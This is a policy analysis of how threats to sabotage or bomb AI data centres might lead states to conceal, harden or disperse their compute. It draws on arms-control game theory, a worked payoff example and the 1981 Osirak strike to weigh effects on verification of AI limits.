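# How threats to attack AI facilities affect secrecy, hardening and verification

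## What is the worry about threatening to attack AI facilities?

Some proposals for limiting the most powerful AI systems rely on threatening to sabotage or bomb the facilities of any state that goes too far. The worry is that a threatened state will hide, bury, scatter or militarize its computers instead of holding back. Outsiders would then lose track of the computers they need to monitor under any limit on AI.

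Those machines are called compute, which means the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house and power those chips. Frontier training means training a model at or near the largest scale and highest capability of the day. Almost everyone who wants to restrain AI, by agreement or by force, starts with compute because it is the only physical ingredient of a frontier model.

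### Why the facilities are easy to hit and easy to see

A developer trains a model by running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch. A single chip would take far too long, so the developer splits the job over tens of thousands of chips or more, which have to exchange results at every step. Short cables make the exchange faster, so builders put the chips in one building or on one campus. The campus also needs substations and sometimes its own power plant to supply the chips with electricity, and cooling equipment because nearly all of that electricity becomes heat.

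A state cannot easily build a frontier model without such a site. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the correlation between the compute that goes into a model and its scores on standard benchmarks at over 95%, and says that the leading companies spend the vast majority of their money on compute.

Data centres are convenient targets because they stay in one place, and an attacker can stop their work by knocking out the power or cooling without damaging a chip. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Data centres came under attack in 2026, so their vulnerability is no longer just theoretical.

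The size of these facilities also makes them easier to monitor. Arms control experts use the term "national technical means" for satellites and other remote tools that a state can use without the other side's help, and these tools are well suited to watching a campus with its own substation. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellite imagery makes undeclared data centres easy to detect, but they were writing when builders had little reason to hide them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that nobody is yet trying very hard to conceal or shield this work, and that this could change.

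### Who has proposed force, and on what conditions

The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023), published in TIME magazine in March 2023, which called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and he expects superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everyone. His moratorium would shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, member states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk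 of nuclear war.

Readers took that last clause in several ways, and Yudkowsky later explained that he meant conventional weapons, not a nuclear first strike. He said he had been so blunt because the dangerous case, in his view, is a government that wrongly expects the others to back down. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, again argues for an international ban backed by force as a last resort.

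The other main proposal does not include the ban. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta. They argue that great powers will act to stop any rival that approaches superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that kept control of such a system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other states will therefore sabotage the project, they argue, and the expectation of sabotage should deter anyone from starting. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think great powers are already in this situation, and they want states to manage it deliberately, with a ladder of escalation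 that all sides understand.

| Rung | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' workplace messages, gets into staff devices, watches facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), quietly spoils training runs, makes chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Attacks data centres or their power plants through computer networks, deletes code |
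| Physical strike | Attacks data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres at once, threatens assets that have nothing to do with AI |

The paper says physical strikes will probably prove unnecessary, and it urges states to build up their cyber options so as to avoid them. A strike threat, in the sense used here, is a declared or implied readiness to disable another state's AI facilities by force. Strike threats and cyber sabotage encourage different defences. Because a missile strike depends on knowing where a facility is, a government that fears one will consider reinforcing its buildings and limiting who knows their location. Sabotage depends on a way in, such as a network connection or a bribed employee, so a government that fears it will cut connections, vet its staff and keep outsiders, including inspectors, out of the building.

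Yudkowsky's airstrike and MAIM's also have different triggers. His is meant to enforce an agreement that defines what is forbidden, so a state that complies knows it has given no cause for a strike. MAIM deters rivals without an agreement, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it requires no lengthy treaty negotiations. But this leaves the trigger vague, since a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. A state can therefore become a target without doing anything new, because a rival government has changed its view of the risk.

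The distinction is less clear in practice, since Yudkowsky's strikes could also fall on countries that never joined. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the article, one user objected that bombing a non-member is not a way of enforcing a treaty. Another replied that a country that stayed outside the Biological Weapons Convention and then openly flouted it might well expect a response, up to military force. Whoever is right about the law, a country outside the agreement would be hard to monitor. It would have no obligation to disclose its data centres, so members would have to rely on satellites and spies, which that country would have the most reason to fear.

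### There is no agreement to enforce yet

Verification means collecting and checking evidence that a party is keeping an agreement. In a typical scheme, each state reports the location and purpose of its facilities to the other parties or an inspectorate, and these facilities become declared sites. Inspectors check that the declared sites hold what the state says they hold, and look for undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centres that the state should have reported but did not. Much of this depends on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the controlled equipment is. If the record breaks, inspectors have to rebuild their inventory, perhaps without the cooperation they had the first time.

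No agreement limiting frontier AI training is in force. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, told Canadian parliamentarians that the world has not yet built the ability to make, verify and enforce an agreement to stop advancing the frontier (testimony on openparliament.ca).

The nearest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue that the United States and China announced after a summit in late September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both official texts. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. It consists of an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for each government to tell the other about AI incidents.

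Two months later, little had been put in writing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent then reported an understanding that a human must always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could not give their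 content or a date. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of these announcements caps anyone's training or lets either government inspect the other's data centres. The incident channel is the most concrete item, but the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests in the same article that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. An incident channel also carries only what a government decides to send, so it can't replace verification, which is meant to establish facts that a government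 would rather keep to itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a moratorium without verification would be ineffective, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would carry on its own work. They also argue that states will go back on their treaties without the threat of force, so a limit depends on that threat. People who worry about strike threats agree that a limit needs verification, but fear that the threats might undermine it.

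### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the argument against strike threats needs all of the following to be true.

1. The threatened state believes the threat.
2. Concealing or hardening its compute protects that state better than complying does.
3. Concealment or hardening is feasible at the scale that frontier training requires.
4. The resulting loss of monitoring costs more than the threat gains in restraint.

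Making a threat of attack credible is harder than advocates of deterrence tend to assume. Mowshowitz argues that every player would have to be confident that at least one other major power takes superintelligence seriously, that this power will act to stop a rival, and that its action will either succeed or end in total war. He doubts that the record supports such confidence. North Korea gambled that nobody would escalate far enough to stop its nuclear programme, and it was right. A threat that nobody believes won't restrain a government or give it a reason to hide its programme. But a threat that is half believed could lead a government to hide its programme without restraining it. A government that puts the chance of an attack at one in ten may well continue a programme it considers vital, yet still think the risk high enough to build a bunker.

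Whether compliance protects a state depends on assurance, a believable promise that states that comply will not be attacked. Yudkowsky's moratorium provides some assurance, because a country that has really shut down its large clusters has none left to bomb, but that country also gives up everything the clusters could have done for it. Under MAIM, states would give up less. They could keep the data centres that serve ordinary customers, and Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to learn to tell these apart from destabilizing projects. But a data centre looks much the same from above whatever its chips are doing, so a state that relies on the distinction has to trust its rivals to draw it correctly.

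Advocates of MAIM are most confident about its feasibility. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push total spending into the several hundreds of billions of dollars, and that hackers, insiders and saboteurs could still reach it. But their argument is about burial, and a state has other options. Mowshowitz thinks developers might avoid obvious, concentrated sites if they accepted some loss of efficiency. Training may also come to need smaller clusters, which are easier to hide. Yudkowsky wants a cap on training compute that falls over time because he expects better algorithms to do the same training with less.

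The last premise requires weighing the threat's benefits against its harms, and it can fail even if the other three hold. By Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate, a threat that drives a programme underground still delays it by several years. They also claim that a state able to threaten sabotage has the leverage to demand inspections. But the loss of monitoring hurts even the state that made the threat, because it can no longer tell whether the threat is working or where it would have to strike. It also hurts third parties who made no threats and would have liked a treaty.

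### Four responses, four effects on monitoring

People who raise this worry often speak of AI programmes "going underground", which runs together several things a threatened state might do.

Concealment means keeping a facility's existence, location or purpose from outsiders. Hiding a site's existence produces undeclared compute, which is the hardest problem for inspectors because they have no known site to visit. Hiding only the purpose is much easier. Outsiders know the building is there but cannot tell whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

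Hardening means making a facility harder to destroy, through burial, blast protection, air defence or backup systems, whether or not its location is known. Placing interceptors beside a declared site doesn't make it harder to inspect. Burial hides a site from overhead observation, but a government can still declare its location and admit inspectors. Hardening arguably even helps verification, since a government confident that its data centre would survive an attack has less to lose by disclosing where it is. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want formal understandings against fortifying data centres, and warn that mere rumours of fortification could cause alarm. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

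A state can disperse its compute over many sites so that no single strike disables all of it. If the state declares every site, dispersal mainly adds to the work of monitoring, because inspectors have more places to visit and more equipment to track. But smaller sites are also easier to leave undeclared, because they look like thousands of ordinary data centres.

Militarization puts the compute under the armed forces or the intelligence services. This changes who may enter the data centre and what its staff may tell an inspector, even though the building may look the same in satellite images. To rivals, a data centre run by an army also looks much more like a bid for dominance than one run by a software company, and under MAIM that impression is itself a reason to attack.

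## Why might a threat make a state hide its compute instead of limiting it?

Theories of coercion and arms control suggest two reasons why a threatened government might hide its compute instead of openly limiting it. It may doubt that complying will protect it, and it may fear that the inspections used to prove compliance would also help an attacker.

### Why a threat needs a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a gunman who threatens to shoot if you take another step must also imply that he won't shoot if you stop. If you expect to be shot either way, you have no reason to stop.

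Scholars long focused on what makes a threat believable, and only recently gave much attention to the accompanying promise not to punish a target that complies. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that a coercer must convince its target of both. In a commentary on American power, Monteiro wrote that adversaries must believe they will be "punished if and only if they defy us". The target judges the promise by the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. Power helps a coercer make threats, but it can make the promise less believable, because a state that can punish easily can also keep punishing or make new demands.

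The steps that make a threat more believable, such as moving forces into place or staking a leader's reputation on acting, also make it harder for the target to believe that the coercer will stand down. Pauly (2024) calls this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*. He studies the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme and concludes that even severe and highly credible threats can fail when the target doesn't trust the coercer to stand down.

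These theories assume that the coercer might have some reason to hurt a target that has complied, and with AI there are several. The owner of a data centre that has stopped training a frontier model still has the chips and could start again, so compliance doesn't remove what the coercer feared. The same chips also support a rival's economy and armed forces. Under MAIM, a state also faces several possible attackers, none of which can make promises for the others, so even if the United States trusted an assurance from China, it would still have to consider an attack by Russia.

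Covert sabotage makes the problem worse, because a developer whose chips keep failing may not be able to tell bad luck from an attack. A state could therefore comply, be sabotaged anyway and never be sure of it. A missile strike is obvious, so a coercer that promises not to launch one can build a record of keeping its word.

But anyone who attacked a great power's data centre would risk a war, and would gain little if the site really were compliant. This gives nuclear-armed states some reason, apart from goodwill, to believe each other's promises of restraint. A small country that cannot retaliate has no such protection and should doubt those promises much more.

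A state's response also depends on what the coercer demands. Schelling distinguished deterrence, the use of threats to keep a target from starting something, from compellence, the use of threats to make it act or stop what it is already doing. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly classes denuclearization as a compellent goal because North Korea would have to give up weapons it already has. Yudkowsky's moratorium is compellent in the same way for any country that already has large clusters. MAIM is meant to deter, but it becomes compellence once a project is under way. A state that gives up something it already has may be weaker afterwards, so it depends more heavily on the coercer's promise not to attack if it complies.

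*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja in AI Frontiers, argues that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully. A promise not to bomb a compliant data centre is easier to believe, because it requires less of the state making it and outsiders can see whether it is kept. Even so, governments that distrust each other as deeply as Hendrycks and Khoja suppose will probably doubt both promises.

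### How inspection can help an attacker

Even a government that trusts the promise has to prove that it is complying, and giving that proof can be dangerous. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on arms, about 2.2% of world output in 2016, when agreements to limit them could leave every party better off. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it wanted, so the question is why states refuse.

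They answer with a model of two states, one of which might arm while the other watches. In each round the watcher either takes some costly action, which could be an invasion, a limited strike or an arms build-up of its own, or makes a peaceful offer. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in arms. An agreement survives only if the possible armer has more to lose from cheating than to gain:

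δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret investment succeeds, k is the cost of that investment, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an investment that has not yet succeeded. R is the largest reward the watcher can offer for compliance. W is the cheater's expected payoff from a conflict after it has armed, P is its payoff if the watcher catches and punishes it, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward a cheater stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. The right side is what it hopes to gain by cheating.

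Any agreement needs a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Sometimes satellites and spies are enough. When they are not, the state being monitored has to let in inspectors, who may learn things that would help the monitoring state win a fight. Monitoring therefore also has a maximum level, the security requirement, above which the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

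In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the forbidden weapon was. With good enough monitoring, the monitoring state would learn of any cheating at once and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. Applied to AI, this means that the enormous value of superintelligence doesn't by itself rule out a limit. The difficulty is that inspectors could learn militarily useful information while checking compliance.

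Coe and Vaynman's history fits the model reasonably well. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, since battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. They failed to limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military models and inspectors would have had to go inside to verify a limit. The British Admiralty objected that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the early 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on inspections for medium-range missiles, and American officials decided that even their own proposal for inspections anywhere at any time would expose too much. Later in the decade, the two sides agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The most striking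 example is Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman trace to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety.

These are case studies, and other factors mattered in all of them. But officials on several sides stated the fear in private documents, where they had little reason to invent it, which is good evidence that it influenced them.

Information from inspections is more useful to a state that is preparing to bomb data centres, so a threat of attack lowers the maximum safe level of inspection. If the threatened state also begins to hide its sites, satellites detect less and the watcher needs more help from inspectors. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an agreement needs an 80% chance of catching a violation. Before the threat, satellites provided 80% on their own, and inspections would have been safe for the inspected state up to 90%. If concealment cuts the satellites'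 share to 40% and the threat lowers the safe maximum to 60%, the agreement is no longer possible. But a threat also makes punishment worse for a cheater that the watcher catches. In the inequality, this lowers P and raises R by the same amount, which on balance reduces the monitoring an agreement needs. Whether a threat helps or hurts depends on which effect is larger, and the model alone can't show which one is.

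### Is a data centre more like a battleship or an aircraft factory?

A frontier data centre, like a battleship under construction, is easy to see from outside. But its chips, like aircraft, can serve both permitted and forbidden uses, so it is harder to tell what the data centre is being used for. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that agreements are hardest to make when outsiders can't easily distinguish a technology's civilian uses from its military ones and the technology is widespread in both the civilian economy and the armed forces. AI meets both conditions.

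How much an inspector's visit would help an attacker depends on the kind of attack. It would add fairly little to a missile strike on a large declared campus, since satellite images already show the buildings and the substation. An inspector might notice which cooling plant has no backup, but an attacker with enough missiles hardly needs to know that. If a site is buried or secret, disclosing its location could decide whether it survives. For cyber sabotage, an attacker wants to know how the network is laid out, what software runs on it and who has access, and an inspector checking what the chips are doing could learn much of that. Inspectors might also learn training methods worth stealing.

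So for today's visible campuses, the trade-off is mild if the danger is a missile and severe if it is sabotage or theft. Once a state has started to hide its sites, the trade-off becomes severe for missiles too, so a state that has concealed a data centre has a reason to keep it concealed even if it later becomes willing to accept a limit.

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI badly:

- Coe and Vaynman assume that arming takes many rounds, which gives the watcher time to react. Building a data centre takes years, but some researchers expect the last steps to superintelligence to go very quickly.
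- They assume that everyone knows at once when a state has succeeded in arming, since it gains bargaining power by showing what it has. A government with a breakthrough in AI might prefer to use it quietly.
- In the basic model a compliant state never looks guilty. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a higher rate makes agreements harder to sustain, because a state may suffer punishment even though it complied.

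False alarms matter most here because a rival with poor monitoring could mistakenly attack a state that has limited its compute. Even if the state fully trusts the rival's intentions, it can't be sure that limiting its compute will protect it.

Coe and Vaynman also suggest, in a footnote, that a broader ban can make cheating easier to see. In theory, the great powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that inspectors would not have to tell lorries from military vehicles. The obvious objection was the harm to the economy. Yudkowsky's moratorium resembles this broad ban because any large cluster an inspector finds is a violation. MAIM spares commercial data centres, so rivals would still have to tell those apart from the facilities it threatens.

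### Striking on suspicion

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study a state deciding whether to invest in a weapon that would shift the balance of power sharply in its favour. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and the rival never has to attack. If the investment might go unnoticed, the state may try to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without proof, sometimes hitting a state that was building nothing.

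MAIM's main weakness is that a threat of attack, which keeps the peace when each side can see what the other is doing, can start an unnecessary war when they can't. Debs and Monteiro treat the ease of observation as fixed. Coe and Vaynman treat it as a choice, because the suspected state could open itself to inspection, and they conclude that uncertainty leads to war only when the inspecting state can't be trusted not to exploit what it learns.

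Their argument holds only if the new weapon would shift power greatly and quickly. The two main critics of MAIM discussed below, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that AI meets this condition. China might stay a few months behind the United States throughout, or steal the American models, and a nuclear arsenal might still deter a country that had superintelligence. If they are right, rivals have less incentive to attack, so a state has less reason to hide its compute. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a gap of a few months could become decisive during what they call an intelligence recursion, when AI systems do AI research without human involvement and progress speeds up.

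The argument also depends on a delay between the investment and its payoff. A reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva calls this delay the model's main innovation, because it gives the threatened side time for a preventive war. Building a data centre leaves a lot of time, but a secret improvement in training methods on chips that a state already owns might leave almost none. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognize the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

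Concealment by some states can lead others to hide their data centres too. It makes rivals more suspicious of ambiguous sites everywhere and more willing to strike them, so compliant states have less reason to trust that compliance will protect them.

### A worked example

None of these authors works through the choice between building openly, building in secret and complying, so the following model is an original illustration with invented values. Let a state value an unlimited AI project at V = 10 and the smaller project that an agreement permits at B = 6. A strike destroys the project and does further damage of L = 10. Concealment costs C = 1. There are three probabilities:

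- s is the chance that a rival strikes a violation it knows about.
- d is the chance that the rival finds a hidden site.
- q is the chance that the rival strikes a declared site that complies.

A state that openly violates the limit keeps V unless the rival strikes, and then it loses V and also suffers L. Its expected payoff is V − s(V + L). A hidden project is struck only if the rival both finds it and acts, so its expected payoff is V − C − ds(V + L). The expected payoff of declared compliance is B − q(B + L).

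| Situation | s | d | q | Open violation | Hidden violation | Declared compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | **10** | 9 | 6 |
| Half-believed threat | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 8 | **8.4** | 5.2 |
| Strong threat, fair detection, good assurance | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 | −8 | 3.6 | **5.2** |
| Strong threat, fair detection, poor assurance | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −8 | **3.6** | 2.8 |
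| Strong threat, poor detection, perfect assurance | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −8 | **7.2** | 6 |

With no threat, the state builds openly, because hiding costs money and gains it nothing. A strong threat makes open building the worst choice by a wide margin, which leaves the state to either limit its compute or hide it. The state complies with the limits if its rival has a fair chance of finding hidden sites and rarely strikes compliant ones. Hiding becomes the better choice if the chance of a mistaken or dishonest strike rises above 15%. It is also the better choice if the rival finds only one hidden site in ten, even when complying carries no risk of a strike.

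A stronger threat doesn't make up for poor detection. If the rival finds only 10% of hidden sites (d = 0.1), a hidden project is still worth 7 to the state, compared with 6 for compliance, even if the rival strikes every violation it finds. If the rival strikes 90% of the violations it finds (s = 0.9) and never hits a compliant site, it has to find at least 17% of hidden sites to get compliance. If it hits one compliant site in five, it has to find at least 34%.

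A threat that a state only half believes can make it hide its compute without limiting it at all. With d = 0.3 and q = 0.05, this happens when the state puts the probability of a strike between 7% and about 63%. Below that range the state is better off building in the open, and above it the state complies.

The result also depends on how much the state wants the forbidden project. With s = 0.9 and q = 0.05, if V were 30 instead of 10, the rival would have to find about two-thirds of hidden sites before complying became the better choice for the state. This is a problem for MAIM, which rests on the claim that superintelligence could bring dominance over everyone else. A government that believes the claim has more reason to accept the risks of a secret project. Coe and Vaynman found that no temptation is too great for an agreement, but their result relied on monitoring that could get close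 to perfect.

The assumption in the example that most favors concealment is its cost of 1. If hiding cost 3, perhaps because an underground site took years longer to build, compliance would be the better choice even in the last row of the table, by 6 to 5.2. The example also treats the probabilities as independent, though Pauly's argument implies that a coercer who works to raise s will often raise q as well. Inspections would lower q by helping a rival recognize compliance, but they may also show the rival where to aim.

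### What critics of MAIM expect states to do

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) applies this reasoning to MAIM. Rivals have to watch each other's AI programmes to know when to sabotage them, so a state that wants to avoid sabotage has good reason to interfere with the watching. Arnold expects extreme secrecy and intensive counterespionage, as in the Cold War, and disinformation that makes a programme look less advanced than it is. For example, China might release false information to convince the United States that it was further behind. This would destabilize MAIM, but Arnold considers it rational because it would protect the Chinese programme from attack.

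Disinformation could succeed because the visible signs of progress are already unreliable. Arnold points to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, which counting chips and data centres would not have revealed. The same signs can also cause false alarms. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was racing ahead and start a sabotage plan, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In the worked example, q measures this kind of mistake.

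Arnold adds that a government that expects its rival to attack its AI programme may decide to attack first, and that the rival can reason in the same way. Revealing that a project was close to success would then be especially dangerous, so states have the most reason to hide their progress when MAIM most depends on rivals being able to see it.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence stable. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly calls for a response. They call this a salami-slicing problem, after the tactic of taking something a little at a time. AI development may also be hard to detect if it moves underground or is spread over many sites. An attack might not work either, since a state could rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

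They also doubt that a government would carry out the threat. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would take an enormous risk by attacking an American data centre. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly concludes that the limits are unclear and the threats doubtful, even though MIRI wants AI development restrained.

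Wildeford and Delaney also describe how the United States could refuse to go along with MAIM. It could promise massive retaliation for any attack, harden its AI facilities and deliberately make it hard for rivals to judge how far its programme had got or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on limits and escalation. Under this option, the country that leads in AI would combine concealment with its own threat of retaliation.

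Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about whether strike threats are credible also weaken the case that such threats cause concealment, unless governments half believe them, as in the second row of the table. A cautious defence ministry would probably half believe a threat from a nuclear-armed rival.

A commenter defending MAIM under their article agreed that a state wanting to escape it could harden and disperse its compute, conceal its progress or threaten all-out retaliation, but argued that states can also make threats against concealment. For example, a rival could announce that it would sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data centre. Other measures, such as keeping compute centralized and reporting its location and use, would need both sides' consent. Another comment defending the paper proposed intelligence recursion as a clear line, since it would probably take months and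 rivals could detect and disrupt it.

A threat to attack concealed sites would work best against large excavations, which take years and are hard to hide during that time. In the terms of the example, the threat raises d by letting the rival act before the site is finished. It does much less about dispersal among ordinary data centres, which requires no digging. Rivals would also have to decide whether a tunnel is meant for chips, missiles or a metro line, and attack if they think it is for chips, so the threat may raise q as well.

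### Would states hide their AI work anyway?

The best reply to this argument is that governments and companies have many reasons for secrecy besides the threat of strikes. Arnold himself says that China would also want to mislead the United States to win the race. Developers guard their methods from competitors, and Arnold warns that the access a rival needs to check on progress could also help it steal the technology. China's political system makes its programmes hard to penetrate with or without threats, and Coe and Vaynman likewise expect closed societies to be harder to monitor. If states would hide their work anyway, strike threats do little extra harm and may restrain some of them.

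If secrecy in the worked example brings a benefit of 2 by protecting the project from thieves and competitors, a hidden project with no threat is worth 11 and an open one 10. The state therefore hides its project before anyone threatens it. A threat can then only push the state towards compliance or leave its choice unchanged.

Fear of competitors and fear of attack give reasons to hide different things. A company worried about competitors protects its training methods and model weights, which it can do without hiding the building. Even this protection has been patchy so far. Arnold calls security at Western laboratories shockingly lax, though he sees signs of improvement, and the commenter who defended MAIM describes present security as terrible. A state that fears a missile strike has a reason to hide the building itself. Most plans for verifying a limit on AI begin by counting data centres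 from orbit, which outsiders can do even if a company keeps its algorithms secret, but not if the buildings are hidden.

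## What did nuclear programmes do after they were attacked?

No state is known to have bombed a data centre to stop a rival from training a model, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in the war that began in February 2026.

Writers on these cases mostly argue about how long each attack delayed a bomb. For monitoring a limit, it also matters how much of the programme inspectors could see before and after the attack, because a strike can delay a programme and still leave outsiders knowing less about it.

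A state can make a bomb from plutonium or enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in a reactor's uranium fuel. Enriching uranium means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, from under 1% to about 90% for a bomb. Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons promise not to build any. They also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material.

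### What inspectors could see at Osirak

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in the mid-1970s. Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb and once said so in public, but Osirak was a poor way to get one. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) describes how closely outsiders watched the reactor. French technicians worked there continuously and filed daily reports. The IAEA planned visits every two to four weeks and would probably have added cameras before the reactor started up. To divert enough plutonium for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times and falsify the operating records. They would also have used more fuel than research needed, and France could have cut off the supply.

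Inspectors had already lost this access once. In September 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq war, Iranian jets raided the nuclear complex, and Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the damaged plant was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed and could still reach the fuel, and the IAEA later accounted for all of it. But the episode showed that an air raid gives a government a plausible excuse to keep inspectors out, whether or not it has anything to hide.

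Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had begun operating.

### What Iraq did next

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that Israel's attack triggered a new covert weapons programme. Shepard (2011), in *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike*, quotes an earlier column by Braut-Hegghammer, which says that Iraq had no organization, staff or money dedicated to getting a bomb before June 1981. By September, according to the column, it had a secret programme with all three and a clear mandate from Saddam.

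Reiter gives the best-known figures for the growth of Iraq's nuclear programme, from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. He takes them from a television interview with Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, and a memoir by Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran the programme. Hamza's reliability is doubtful. Saddam's son-in-law, who defected, called him a "professional liar", and a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him came to think he exaggerated. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's lower figure of 5,000 people in the covert programme. The starting figure of 400 is also hard to reconcile with Braut-Hegghammer's account, unless it counts everyone in Iraq's nuclear programme and not only people working on a weapon.

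The growth was probably slower than these totals suggest. Fields writes in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that the programme made fitful progress until 1987. The Duelfer Report, the American survey of Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, dates the secret enrichment effort to the mid-1980s. According to a passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), the loss of the reactor "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program". The sources agree that Iraq turned to secrecy, but not on how fast the programme grew or how large it became.

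Iraq stayed in the NPT. Jafar persuaded Saddam that leaving would confirm their enemies' suspicions, and by Reiter's account he said, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could truthfully report that Iraq's reactor was gone, which made the country look harmless. Meanwhile, the KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their factories and to block the heat that reconnaissance might detect. It also showed them how to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing, so they could rebuild quickly.

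The deception worked for most of a decade. During the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition bombed the Iraqi nuclear sites it knew about. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Shepard quotes, writes that UN inspectors then found a huge weapons infrastructure that Western intelligence had missed completely. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, adds in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that inspectors had to destroy what the bombing had missed.

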